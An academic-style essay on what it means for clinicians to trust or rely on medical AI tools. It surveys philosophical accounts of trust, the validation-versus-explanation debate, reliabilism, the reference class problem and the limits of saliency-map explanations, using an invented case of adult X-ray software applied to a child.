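A clinician who says she trusts a prediction tool may mean only that she expects it to be right. She may also mean that she no longer checks it, or that she would feel wronged if it failed her. Philosophers disagree about which of these attitudes is trust, and some argue that nobody can properly trust software. Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", but philosophers also disagree about when a clinician may stop checking a tool and who has let her down when it goes wrong.

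### Failure and betrayal

Hanhart and Zohar contrast relying on a bridge with trusting a colleague. A colleague who breaks a commitment she could have kept has betrayed the people who counted on her, while a bridge that collapses has only failed.

The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper set the terms of the modern debate, treated the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates her point with a lecturer who notices that someone passes his door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as his cue to go and teach. If the person doesn't come by one day, the lecturer has no grounds for complaint unless the person had promised to knock.

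Baier thought that trust is reliance plus a belief in the other person's goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes her description of trust as reliance on someone's "good will toward one", as distinct from "their dependable habits". In 1996, Karen Jones kept the goodwill requirement and added a confident expectation that the trusted person will be moved "by the thought that you are counting on her". Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. According to Nguyen, most theorists have since dropped the emphasis on goodwill.

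Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment, as De Proost and Pozzi (2024) explain in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment may be a promise, or it may come with a role, such as a parent's commitment to care for a child. To distrust someone is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it.

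Sometimes neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. In Hawley's example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and shares the leftovers. Someone in the office may come to rely on them, but the colleague never undertook to feed anyone, so she doesn't betray anyone if she eats everything herself one day.

### The argument against trusting AI

Hatherley applies accounts of this kind to medical AI. He describes a burglar, Stan, who has watched a homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and who relies on her to do so again. He also describes Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness and goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan seems to trust anyone. Hatherley's argument then runs roughly as follows:

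1. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them.
2. What trust adds is either a belief that the other party has the right motives toward us, or a judgment that it ought to do what we count on it to do, so that we could blame it for failing.
3. AI systems have no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame them.
4. So people can rely on AI systems, and the systems can be reliable, but people cannot trust them and the systems cannot be trustworthy.

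Baier's and Jones's accounts supply one sort of motive for step 2. Russell Hardin supplies another, that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. Hardin applied this to machines in 2002, writing that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests. Hawley's commitments would fit into step 2 just as well.

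To support step 3, Hatherley imagines an AI system whose wrong diagnosis leads to a patient's death. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be odd to blame the software. He compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise.

His main concern is patients. If AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them. He thinks the effect would be slight if AI stayed a tool like a stethoscope, since patients would still trust the doctor who interprets its output.

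Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI can be relied on but not trusted. The paper divides theories of trust into three groups. Affective theories require the trusted party to have motives such as goodwill, and normative theories require a party who can be held responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy rational theories, which treat trust as a calculation, but Ryan argues that these describe reliance rather than trust. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy treats it as a person and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

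### How well the steps hold up

Some writers on machine learning would reject the claim that trust is more than reliance. Hatherley quotes Zachary Lipton, who says that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, an accurate enough model is trustworthy. The burglar example makes this view hard to accept, because Stan may be very confident about Monday and still not seem to trust the homeowner.

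But the burglar example can't show what Stan's reliance on the homeowner lacks that would make it trust. He thinks she has no goodwill toward his plan, but he has also watched her house for a month and will presumably check that she has left before he breaks in. His checking would explain equally well why he doesn't trust her. The example is therefore compatible with theories on which trusting means checking less, and those theories don't require the trusted party to have motives.

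Step 2 limits trust to agents, meaning beings that can have motives and obligations. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) points out that philosophers already accept that people can trust themselves, animals and institutions, and that infants can trust their parents. These cases don't all meet the same conditions.

One of Hatherley's own examples also raises a problem for his argument. He imagines someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth. He says that this trust is mistaken and may not oblige the dermatologist to do anything. But the person does trust her. If trust can exist without creating an obligation, then an AI system's inability to bear obligations may make trust in it mistaken, but not impossible.

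Hatherley's conclusion is probably best read as saying that people can trust a machine, but that their trust is unwarranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions necessary for it don't exist, as between people who feel only antagonism toward each other. A patient who believes that a chatbot cares about her has the attitude that Baier described, but the chatbot has no goodwill for her to rely on.

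Few people in the debate dispute step 3, that AI systems lack motives and cannot answer for what they do. A chatbot can write that it has double-checked a dose, but nobody can hold it to that. The company that sells a tool, however, makes something close to a commitment in Hawley's sense when its label states that the software detects a disease in adults, and it can break that commitment. Hatherley doesn't deny this, because he limits his argument to trust between individuals and sets aside trust in groups and institutions. Even if his argument succeeds, a clinician may still trust the people behind the tool.

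### Trust as reliance without checking

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley that trust in medical AI requires no motives. In Hanhart and Zohar's restatement of this account, trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while doing less to monitor and control whatever makes it reliable. In the original description of how this trust might develop, which Nickel quotes, a physician tries the tool often enough to form beliefs about its performance and pattern of errors. She then trusts it when she relies on it without updating those beliefs and makes little effort to check.

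Ferrario and colleagues call this relaxed reliance simple trust. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, describe two further layers of Ferrario and colleagues' model. In reflective trust, the user hands over control only after assessing how reliable the system is for the task. In paradigmatic trust, she no longer makes that assessment, but only because her earlier reflective trust turned out well. A doctor who never checked whether a tool works and one who stopped checking after good results would ordinarily behave the same way, but the model places them in different layers.

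Nickel objects that this account leaves out what anyone owes the doctor. On this account, her trust means only that she has formed some beliefs and stopped revising them, which is a matter of her own habits. If her trust proves unwise, he says, she has only herself to blame.

Nguyen also defines trust by the absence of questioning, but thinks objects can betray us. A walker who trusts the ground steps on it while thinking of other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he tests each step, so he relies on the ground without trusting it. This trust is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees, and a person can have an occasional doubt and still trust.

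According to Nguyen, the things we trust in this way become part of our own thinking and acting, so a climber may feel betrayed by a rope much as she would by a failing memory or shaky hands. The feeling isn't moral criticism, and Nguyen doesn't offer this account as a replacement for theories of trust between people.

Nguyen argues that a climber can trust a rope itself, not only its manufacturer, because with an old rope the manufacturer's intentions matter less than how climbers have used and abused it since. The same applies to hospital software, whose accuracy can change with a new scanner or a new group of patients even when the company's intentions stay the same.

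### Trust in a stated contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and two co-authors (2020) argue that a user trusts a model to meet a contract, meaning some specific behaviour, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A person trusts the model with respect to a contract if she believes that it can meet the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. If she sees no risk, the question of trust doesn't arise. They want the contract to be explicit and to include the context, because a medical classifier may do well on samples like its training data and badly on others.

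Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing which cases it gets right, not on its general accuracy. They illustrate this with a model whose overall accuracy is no better than chance. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 of 100 adults but only 10 of 100 children. A user who knows only that it is right half the time should ignore it, but one who knows that most of its errors are in children can rely on it for adults.

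They call trust warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. One test is to imagine making the model worse. The user's trust was warranted if it would fall, but not if she would carry on as before because she likes the design of the screen, even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that a user's belief that the system will keep its contract may be unrelated to whether the system is trustworthy.

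### Trust that binds those who invite it

Nickel wants an account of trust that explains why a misled clinician has a complaint against someone. He proposes that she trusts a tool when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority, the power to settle a question she would otherwise have settled by her own judgment. Her reasons must be that she expects the tool to perform well and that this is what it is for.

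A doctor who used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment might now decide mostly from a colour-coded risk score. The software can't have an obligation to get the score right, but Nickel argues that the people who designed and deployed it can. They invited her to hand over part of her judgment, so they owe it to her to make sure the tool works.

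The clinician will probably never meet the software's developers. Nickel compares her to someone in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. She trusts the developers through their software, much as a listener forms a view of a composer through the music.

Nickel adds four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound. What question does the clinician give the tool authority over? Are there good reasons to give it that authority? Does she have access to those reasons? Has she kept the authority within proper limits?

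On his theory, someone who hands over authority only for lack of a better option isn't trusting. A nurse whose hospital requires her to follow a risk score may be in that position. Yet the people who installed the score seem to owe her at least as much care as they owe a willing user. If so, much of their obligation comes from deploying the tool, and whether she trusts it matters less.

Starke and Ienca adopt a version of Nickel's definition but focus on how trust and distrust go wrong. They combine three distinctions: whether the user trusts or distrusts the system, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the user's reasons are good. They approve of only two of the eight combinations: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons.

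They consider trust misplaced when a patient trusts a sound system merely because it is convenient, even though its advice will probably help her. Someone who trusts for such reasons will sooner or later trust a bad system too. Their example of justified distrust is a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that the developers trained a diagnostic system only on other populations.

That example works because Starke and Ienca treat trust as a relation between a person, a system and a task. Most of their other examples call a system trustworthy or untrustworthy as a whole. That approach fits a charlatan better than a tool that does well with most patients. The minority patient has no reason to think the system is bad for everyone.

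### Trust in the institutions behind the tool

Hanhart and Zohar accept Ferrario and colleagues' definition, in which trusting an output means relaxing the checks on it. They argue that a clinician therefore shouldn't trust the output for the patient in front of her, and should rely on it only as far as someone has validated it. Trust belongs instead with the developer, the regulator, the hospital that bought the tool and those who monitor it locally, because they can all make commitments and be held responsible for breaking them.

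They think a doctor who has good reason to trust these parties may begin, without noticing, to rely on whatever the tool reports. They call this "the characteristic error of algorithmic diagnosis". They leave open whether Hatherley is right that such systems can never be trusted.

The distinction between trusting a tool and relying on it is a little too sharp. A doctor usually knows that someone validated a tool on patients like hers only because the maker, a regulator or a journal told her so. Her trust in these sources is therefore part of her reason for relying on the output. That trust isn't enough by itself, because the sources may have told her nothing about patients like the one she is treating.

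De Proost and Pozzi report that in 2017 Hawley favoured dropping the distinction between trust and reliance for groups, arguing that people can criticise and improve institutions without it. They nevertheless extend her commitment account of trust to hospitals, which seems reasonable because a hospital can make a promise, break it and apologise.

### An adult tool used on a child

An invented case shows how the accounts differ. A hospital has installed software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. The label restricts it to adults, but the hospital's system runs it on every chest X-ray. An emergency doctor has used it for a year. At first she compared its marks with her own reading, but they nearly always agreed, and she gradually stopped comparing.

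A clinician opens the X-ray of a six-year-old with a fever, and the software marks nothing. She knows the child's age, but it doesn't occur to her that the software is meant for adults, and she sends the child home with undiagnosed pneumonia.

None of these philosophers discusses this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | The doctor's mistake | Who was let down | Recommendation |
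|---|---|---|---|
| Hatherley, Ryan | She relied on the tool where nobody had shown it to be reliable | The family, by people; the software can't let anyone down | Ask how reliable the tool is, and keep trust and blame for people |
| Ferrario and colleagues | She stopped monitoring because of experience with adults | Nobody, beyond the doctor's own misjudgment | Monitor again when the kind of patient changes |
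| Nguyen | She never raised the question of whether the tool suited this patient | The doctor, by the tool, but only as her own memory might let her down | Start questioning at known hazards |
| Jacovi and Miller | She assumed that a contract about adults covered a child | Nobody broke the contract, if it covered only adults | State the contract with its context, and test it on matching cases |
| Nickel | She gave the tool authority over a question outside its function | The doctor, if anyone invited her to use it on children | Limit the questions on which the tool has authority |
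| Starke and Ienca | She trusted a tool that did not deserve it for this task | Their classification doesn't assign fault | Withhold trust for children while keeping it for adults |
| Hanhart and Zohar | She let trust in the institutions stand in for evidence about this patient | The doctor and the family, if an institution broke a commitment | Trust the institutions, and rely on the output only as far as it has been validated |

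The column on who was let down depends most on the details of the case. If the maker stated the age limit clearly, it made no commitment about children. Like the colleague who brought too much lunch, it would then be neither an appropriate object of trust nor of distrust on Hawley's account. If a salesperson had told the hospital that the software handles every chest X-ray, the doctor and the hospital would both have a complaint against the maker.

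The hospital is harder to excuse, because it arguably invited the doctor to use the software's result by showing it on a child's X-ray. Nickel counts those who deploy a tool among the people with obligations, so on his account the doctor can fairly say the hospital let her down. Ferrario and colleagues' definition doesn't support that complaint, though it doesn't rule out a complaint on other grounds.

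The parents' position is simpler, because they trusted the doctor and she had a doctor's commitment to their child. In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Klincewicz expects people whose care goes wrong in this way to blame medicine as an institution as well. He thinks patients will also have reason to feel betrayed by doctors who too easily adopted an unquestioning attitude to the software.

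Suppose instead that the child is healthy and the software is right. This would probably happen often, since an adult chest X-ray tool mostly kept its accuracy on children in the Freiburg study. Nobody is harmed, and a doctor who judged by results would see no mistake.

The doctor's trust still fails Jacovi and Miller's test. She had never checked how well the software read children's X-rays, so she would have trusted it just as much if it had been much worse at this. Starke and Ienca would also call her trust misplaced because, as they argue about trust based on convenience, a habit of trusting a system without assessing it will fail on some other occasion.

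### Which differences matter in practice

Most of the disagreement between Hatherley and Ferrario and colleagues is verbal, in that it disappears once both sides replace the word "trust" with a description. Hatherley can agree that a doctor may rely on software while checking it less, and Ferrario and colleagues can agree that software has no motives and deserves no blame. They differ over whether to call the doctor's attitude trust. Whether a hospital is trustworthy or merely reliable seems an equally verbal question here, provided that people can still hold the hospital to account.

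Whether we speak of "trust" or "reliance" might still affect whom people blame. Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI will lead people to hold the software responsible and excuse its developers. Nickel doubts this, and thinks the number of people who make and run a tool better explains confusion about responsibility. An experiment could help settle this psychological question.

Using the word "trust" loosely also makes research harder to interpret. When researchers survey clinicians about how much they trust a tool, one may report how accurate she thinks it is and another how rarely she checks it. Jacovi and Miller add that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing of interest, because the users have nothing at stake.

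Writers disagree about whether a clinician may ever stop checking a tool's outputs. Hanhart and Zohar object to any attitude toward an output that involves no longer validating it. Nguyen thinks that people with limited time and attention often have to accept things without question. In the earlier invented example, the clinician got her best results by deferring to the tool for every patient within its scope, which suggests that she doesn't need to check each answer.

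A doctor can check whether a tool's answer is right and whether the tool has been tested on patients like hers. The emergency doctor could defend no longer comparing the software's marks with her own reading in adults, but she was wrong to stop asking which patients the software was for. Ferrario and colleagues' definition covers relaxing either check, so a doctor who follows it needs to decide which one she is relaxing.

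Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that gives about the right kind of advice. It tells runners not to trust stiles, bridges and other wooden structures, to slow down for a few strides at each one, and to speed up again on the other side. The emergency doctor could use a patient's age as a similar cue to slow down. Checking it takes a second, and she can still read adults' X-rays at her usual pace.

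This works only for limits that a clinician can see, and she could not see how Epic had dated the onset of sepsis. For hidden limits, Nickel's account and Hanhart and Zohar's give better guidance than a definition that mentions only the user's own monitoring. On their accounts, she should find out who has taken on checking the tool's limits, and report a failure to them instead of treating it as a private lapse.

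The accounts also differ on how to interpret a correct result. A doctor who thinks of trust only as confidence gained from experience may take a correct result on a six-year-old as a reason to use the software on more children. On Jacovi and Miller's account, she should first ask whether anyone has tested it on children.

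## What justifies relying on an opaque prediction for one patient

The emergency doctor never asked which patients the chest X-ray software was for. Even if she had asked, and learned that it was accurate in tests on thousands of adults, she couldn't have followed how it got from the pixels of an X-ray to its marks. A tool is opaque when its users can't follow how it reached its output, and the most accurate diagnostic tools are opaque even to the engineers who built them. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) thinks that much of the debate about trusting such tools is really about whether a clinician is justified in using their output when deciding what to do.

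### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm describes two answers. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque tool's output if the tool has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also gets an explanation that lets her understand why the tool produced this output.

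The two views contradict each other about a validated tool that gives no explanations, but someone can reject both. For example, a doctor might refuse to rely on IDx-DR for a 17-year-old because the trial behind its authorisation included nobody under 22. Such a doctor thinks that passing the usual tests isn't always enough, and may also think that explaining the result wouldn't fix the problem.

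### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for relying on tests rather than explanations in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would prevent its return, but trials eventually showed the theory was false. Grote (2023) summarises the argument in *The Allure of Simplicity*: medicine and machine learning both produce things that work before anyone understands the causes, so the same standards should apply to both, preferably randomised trials.

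Patients can also die because a hospital insists on explanations. If an opaque tool finds 90 of 100 cancers and a more understandable one finds 85, a hospital that chooses the second will miss five more. Doctors' judgment isn't transparent either, since a radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance often can't say how.

London wants regulators to limit each tool to the specific tasks for which its accuracy has been validated, a restriction that Holm's wording of the Validation View leaves out. London's argument therefore wouldn't justify a doctor's using software on a child if it had been validated only for adults.

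### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. A person with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree in front of her without knowing any optics. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the algorithm that produced it is reliable most of the time.

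They take their formal definition from earlier work on computer simulations. It compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that an unreliable process produced the first results by luck)

Four kinds of evidence indicate that a system is reliable. Developers can check it against known solutions and experimental data, and they can test whether its results are an artefact of how they built the model. The other two kinds are the system's record of successes and failures and the judgment of experts.

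Grote objects that the definition is very easy to satisfy. If the unreliable process is right half the time, a dosing system that is right 55 percent of the time meets the inequality, but no hospital should use it. He also finds the four indicators too vague, because nobody has turned them into tests with pass marks for medical tools.

Durán and Jongsma don't require explanations, because explanations raise the original problem again. Developers typically explain an opaque algorithm by running a second program that reports which factors mattered. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that report, and she usually can't follow how the second program works either.

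*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a published reply, points out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They write that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They could fix this by treating transparency as one more useful indicator, as they do elsewhere in the same passage.

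The reply's objection about time is harder to answer. Véliz and colleagues imagine a tool that grades cancers and has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the tool still treats these patients' doubtful scans as serious. Some of them have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to detect because nobody sees what the tumour would have done if left alone. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. That may be too strong, since checking the tool's grades against pathologists' findings in new cases could at least show that the grades had become less accurate.

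Durán and Jongsma can accept the example because they say that reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. But then the claim that a tool is reliable is incomplete without where, when and for whom.

They also distinguish between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Two doctors may both accept a tool's warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. A reliable prediction doesn't settle which of them is right.

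### The case for requiring explanations

Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making, in which the doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch (2020), who argue that opaque tools conflict with this ideal. In the example, a tool ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. She asks why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only reply that the tool is usually right. Holm thinks this answer isn't enough for her to make an informed choice.

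Véliz and colleagues strengthen this argument by noting that a recommended treatment may depend on a hidden judgment about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. A patient who would judge this differently can't tell whether that judgment has been made for her.

The argument applies much better to recommendations than to findings. A negative result for retinopathy, for example, involves no trade-off between pain and years of life. Holm accepts that clinicians may sometimes defer to a tool simply because it is accurate, and he limits the extra requirement to decisions that the doctor and patient ought to share.

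Even for those decisions, an explanation of the output may not answer the patient's question of why removing both breasts would help her. It would show which facts in her record affected the ranking, but the tool may have learned associations that aren't causes. Suppose it favours the operation because surgeons in the training data mostly performed it on fitter women, who would have done well without it. A faithful explanation would then give her grounds to doubt the recommendation without showing that the operation would help her.

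Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, report that Florian Boge and Axel Mosig hold a more demanding version of the view, in which an explanation in medicine should be testable and tied to a hypothesis about causes. Such an explanation would answer the patient, but a coloured map of an image or a list of influential factors doesn't meet that standard.

Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor needs to be able to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. They want tools to rank several suitable options, with information about risks, so that the patient can still choose according to her own values. This would address much of the problem in Holm's example, because the woman could learn from ordinary medical evidence what each operation achieves. She still wouldn't know why the tool ranked one of them first.

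### The argument for a single patient

A reliabilist who defends acting on one output can set out the reasoning like this:

1. The tool is reliable for cases of kind K.
2. This patient is a case of kind K.
3. Nothing known about this patient defeats the inference from 1 and 2.
4. So relying on the tool's output for this patient is justified.

Validation supports the first premise. When a clinician misjudges a tool's scope, that premise is usually still true, but the second or third is false. In the case of the six-year-old with pneumonia, K is adults, so the second premise is false even though the software was reliable for K. The doctor could make the second premise true by widening K to "people who have chest X-rays", but the tests on adults would no longer support the first.

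The third premise fails when a patient belongs to K but has some feature that makes the tool's usual record a poor guide. For example, a patient who has had part of a lung removed is still an adult, but the operation takes away much of the reason to think the software's reading is right, without showing that it is wrong. Epistemologists call a fact like this an undercutting defeater. If the doctor can see a tumour on an X-ray that the software labels normal, the tumour is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the output is false.

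The word "known" in the third premise is ambiguous. The child's age was on the emergency doctor's screen, so it should count as known even though she didn't think about it. But a nurse who got an alert from the first Epic Sepsis Model had no way of seeing that a doctor's antibiotic order could raise the score. The third premise was true for her if only her own knowledge counts, but if everything known to anyone counts, no clinician could ever be sure of the premise. A sensible standard would include what the clinician knows and what she could reasonably be expected to find out.

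### The reference class problem

Every patient belongs to many groups, and a tool's accuracy may differ between them. Philosophers use the term "reference class problem" for the difficulty of choosing which group's figures to use.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has compared 4,000 negative results from a retinopathy tool with full eye examinations. A doctor is considering a negative result for a 68-year-old woman who has had diabetes for 20 years and whose photograph barely passed the quality check.

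| Group | Negative results checked | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Over 65 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Diabetes for 15 years or more | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Photograph barely acceptable | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Over 65, with diabetes for 15 years or more | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Diabetes for 15 years or more, photograph barely acceptable | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| All three features | 12 | 1 | 8% |

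The woman belongs to every group in the table. Her age makes the result look more reliable than average, but her years with diabetes make it look less reliable. The first two premises are true whichever row the doctor uses for K, but the chance of error ranges from 2 to 15 percent depending on the row.

A common rule is to use the narrowest group for which there are good figures. The narrowest group here has 12 people in it, and one error among 12 is compatible with a true error rate from 0.2 to 38 percent. If the doctor goes back to groups defined by two features, she has to choose between error rates of 5 and 15 percent, and neither group is contained in the other. She could also keep dividing, by handedness or month of birth, until the group contained only this woman. The error rate in that group would be either 0 or 100 percent, and to find out which, the doctor would have to do the eye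 examination that the tool was meant to avoid.

Medical knowledge helps with the choice. Long-standing diabetes makes retinopathy more likely, and a poor photograph can hide lesions, so the doctor has good reason to consider both and to ignore handedness. A statistician could combine the features in a model instead of choosing one row, but she would have to assume something about how they combine, for example that a poor photograph doubles the risk at every age.

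The choice of group often makes no difference to the decision. If the doctor orders a full examination whenever the chance of error is above 1 percent, she would order one whichever row of the table she used. With a threshold of 20 percent, she would accept the result in every row, although the smallest group is too small to rule out a higher risk. The choice matters when her threshold is in between, such as 6 percent.

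When a patient is outside the tool's scope, the table lacks the row the doctor needs. Suppose the woman had also had laser treatment on her retina, and none of the 4,000 had. Every figure in the table would still be correct, but the doctor might use one without noticing that the hospital had never checked the tool on anyone who'd had that treatment.

### Evidence about groups and decisions about one person

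Hanhart and Zohar argue that regulatory clearance, a hospital's decision to buy a tool and published performance figures don't justify relying on its output for an individual patient, even when taken together. They reason that performance figures describe a population while a doctor owes her decision to a person, and that no improvement in the data would change this. They accept the results of a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the sensitivity of mammogram reading from 73.8 to 80.5 percent without lowering specificity. But they say a doctor who signs a report has to know what the tool did with the image in front of her.

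They are right that an AUROC of 0.96 "entails nothing" about whether the tool classified a particular patient correctly. It isn't even the probability that a result is correct. But a doctor rarely needs her evidence to entail a conclusion. If 96 of every 100 negative results are right for patients like hers, and she knows nothing else relevant, she has good reason to expect her patient's negative result to be right.

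If evidence about groups could never justify a decision about one patient, doctors couldn't act on a potassium level or prescribe a pill for high blood pressure either. Laboratories learn how often a blood test misleads by using it on groups of people, and a drug trial measures an average effect. Grote notes that this average doesn't determine the best treatment for one patient.

Hanhart and Zohar could reply that doctors can check a drug's effect or a laboratory result in the individual patient. A doctor can measure whether the pill has lowered her patient's blood pressure, and a laboratory can test a second sample. Rerunning a fixed algorithm on the same photograph would not check its result. But an ophthalmologist can check it by examining the patient's eye, though at greater cost.

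How thoroughly clinicians can check a prediction depends on the material they have. Hanhart and Zohar describe an observational study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. When radiologists reading chest CT scans disagreed with an AI mark, they investigated it by scrolling through neighbouring slices and comparing earlier scans. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to investigate with. In two of the three departments, radiologists simply accepted or dismissed the AI's output.

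Hanhart and Zohar also point out that a doctor can question a colleague and hold her responsible. This distinguishes a radiologist from a tool, but it doesn't answer the objection, because doctors also rely on blood analysers, which they can't question.

They have a better reply, which is that a radiologist's mistakes are mostly scattered, while a tool's tend to fall on the same kinds of patient in every hospital that uses it. Suppose a radiologist is right 90 percent of the time with every kind of patient, and a tool is always right about nine tenths of patients and always wrong about the rest. If a doctor knows nothing about her patient, the two are equally reliable. If she learns that her patient is in the tenth the tool gets wrong, the radiologist's chance of being right is still 90 percent and the tool's is zero. Knowing what kind of patient she has therefore matters much more when she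 uses the tool. Blood tests can have the same weakness (kidney failure raises BNP, for example), but doctors have had decades to learn these exceptions.

Grote argues that tools should also be treated differently from drugs because a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to the clinic better than a tool's accuracy does. He cites a retinopathy tool that had outperformed specialists during training but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in poor light at a hospital in Thailand. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Cleared diagnostic tools generally stay fixed, but the cameras and patients they are used with change. The difference between tools and drugs is still a matter of degree, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers of science dispute how far drug trial results can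 be extended.

These replies leave open that evidence about groups can sometimes justify relying on an output. They support the claim that such evidence must come with reasons to think the patient resembles the group in the ways that matter, and that these reasons are often harder to get for a prediction tool than for a pill. The second and third premises of the reliabilist argument require such reasons.

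Hanhart and Zohar sometimes seem to make only the weaker claim. They describe reliance as "warranted to the degree that it is validated", and they want trainees to be able to say which population a tool was validated on and whether their patient belongs to it. They also compare such a tool to a drug, whose prescriber needn't know how to make it but must know when not to give it. None of this would make sense if evidence about groups never counted. The stronger claim would also rule out the alternatives to the tool, because an ophthalmologist's examination of one retina also has an error rate.

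### Whether an explanation would reveal an out-of-scope case

Explanations can show that a tool bases its predictions on the wrong features. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of deep-learning models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on features like text printed on the image, the image's edges and the position of the patient's shoulders. A saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, could show a radiologist that a model was responding to a label in the corner. She would then have good reason to ignore its prediction and to expect worse results at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently.

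An explanation might also reveal that a tool's prediction doesn't suit the decision a doctor is making. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A doctor deciding which patients could safely go home would be alarmed to see asthma listed as lowering the risk. London replies that the network's predictions were accurate for patients who get the usual care, and that using them for a different decision would be a mistake. He would prevent this by stating and testing which decisions the network is for. That is more dependable than relying on an explanation, but an explanation could still warn a doctor whose hospital hadn't done it.

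An explanation would help with only some of the children's X-rays. If software meant for adults flagged a two-year-old's heart as enlarged and its map highlighted the thymus, a paediatric radiologist might recognise the mistake at once. But the software marked nothing when it missed the six-year-old's pneumonia, so a map might have shown nothing odd.

An explanation describes how the tool processed this patient's data, but the tool's scope depends on which patients it was tested on. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't identify those patients, so it can give only indirect signs that a case is out of scope.

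Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 patients are outside a tool's scope, and that the tool's explanation looks odd for 40 of them and for 90 of the other 900. When a doctor sees an odd explanation, the chance that her patient is out of scope rises from 10 percent to 31 percent (40 of 130), so the odd explanation is a useful warning. When the explanation looks sensible, the chance falls only to 7 percent (60 of 870), so she shouldn't treat it as proof that the tool suits her patient.

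### Unfaithful explanations

The example assumes that the explanation correctly describes what the tool did, and it may not. For this reason, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring explanations for opaque tools. They point out that an interpretable model explains its output with the same function that produced it. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards, outside that function, so it can give a plausible reason that played no part in the result. They note that requiring explanations for opaque tools would at present mean using post hoc explanations.

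Explanations of an opaque model's predictions may be least dependable for out-of-scope patients. If developers explain the model using a simpler one fitted to imitate it on ordinary patients, the two may diverge on unusual patients. The doctor would then see a familiar-looking explanation that doesn't match how the tool handled the case.

Researchers have found this kind of problem in saliency maps. Grote reports that Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one with random settings. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. In both tests, the maps often looked the same. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't show what it has learned. A later study of medical images had similar results.

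Even a faithful map shows only which areas influenced the prediction, and the doctor has to guess which features in those areas mattered. Holm calls this the interpretability gap. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung will tend to assume that the tool relied on the same shadow she noticed, and will become more confident in her own reading. Holm thinks a written description of the relevant features would help close the gap.

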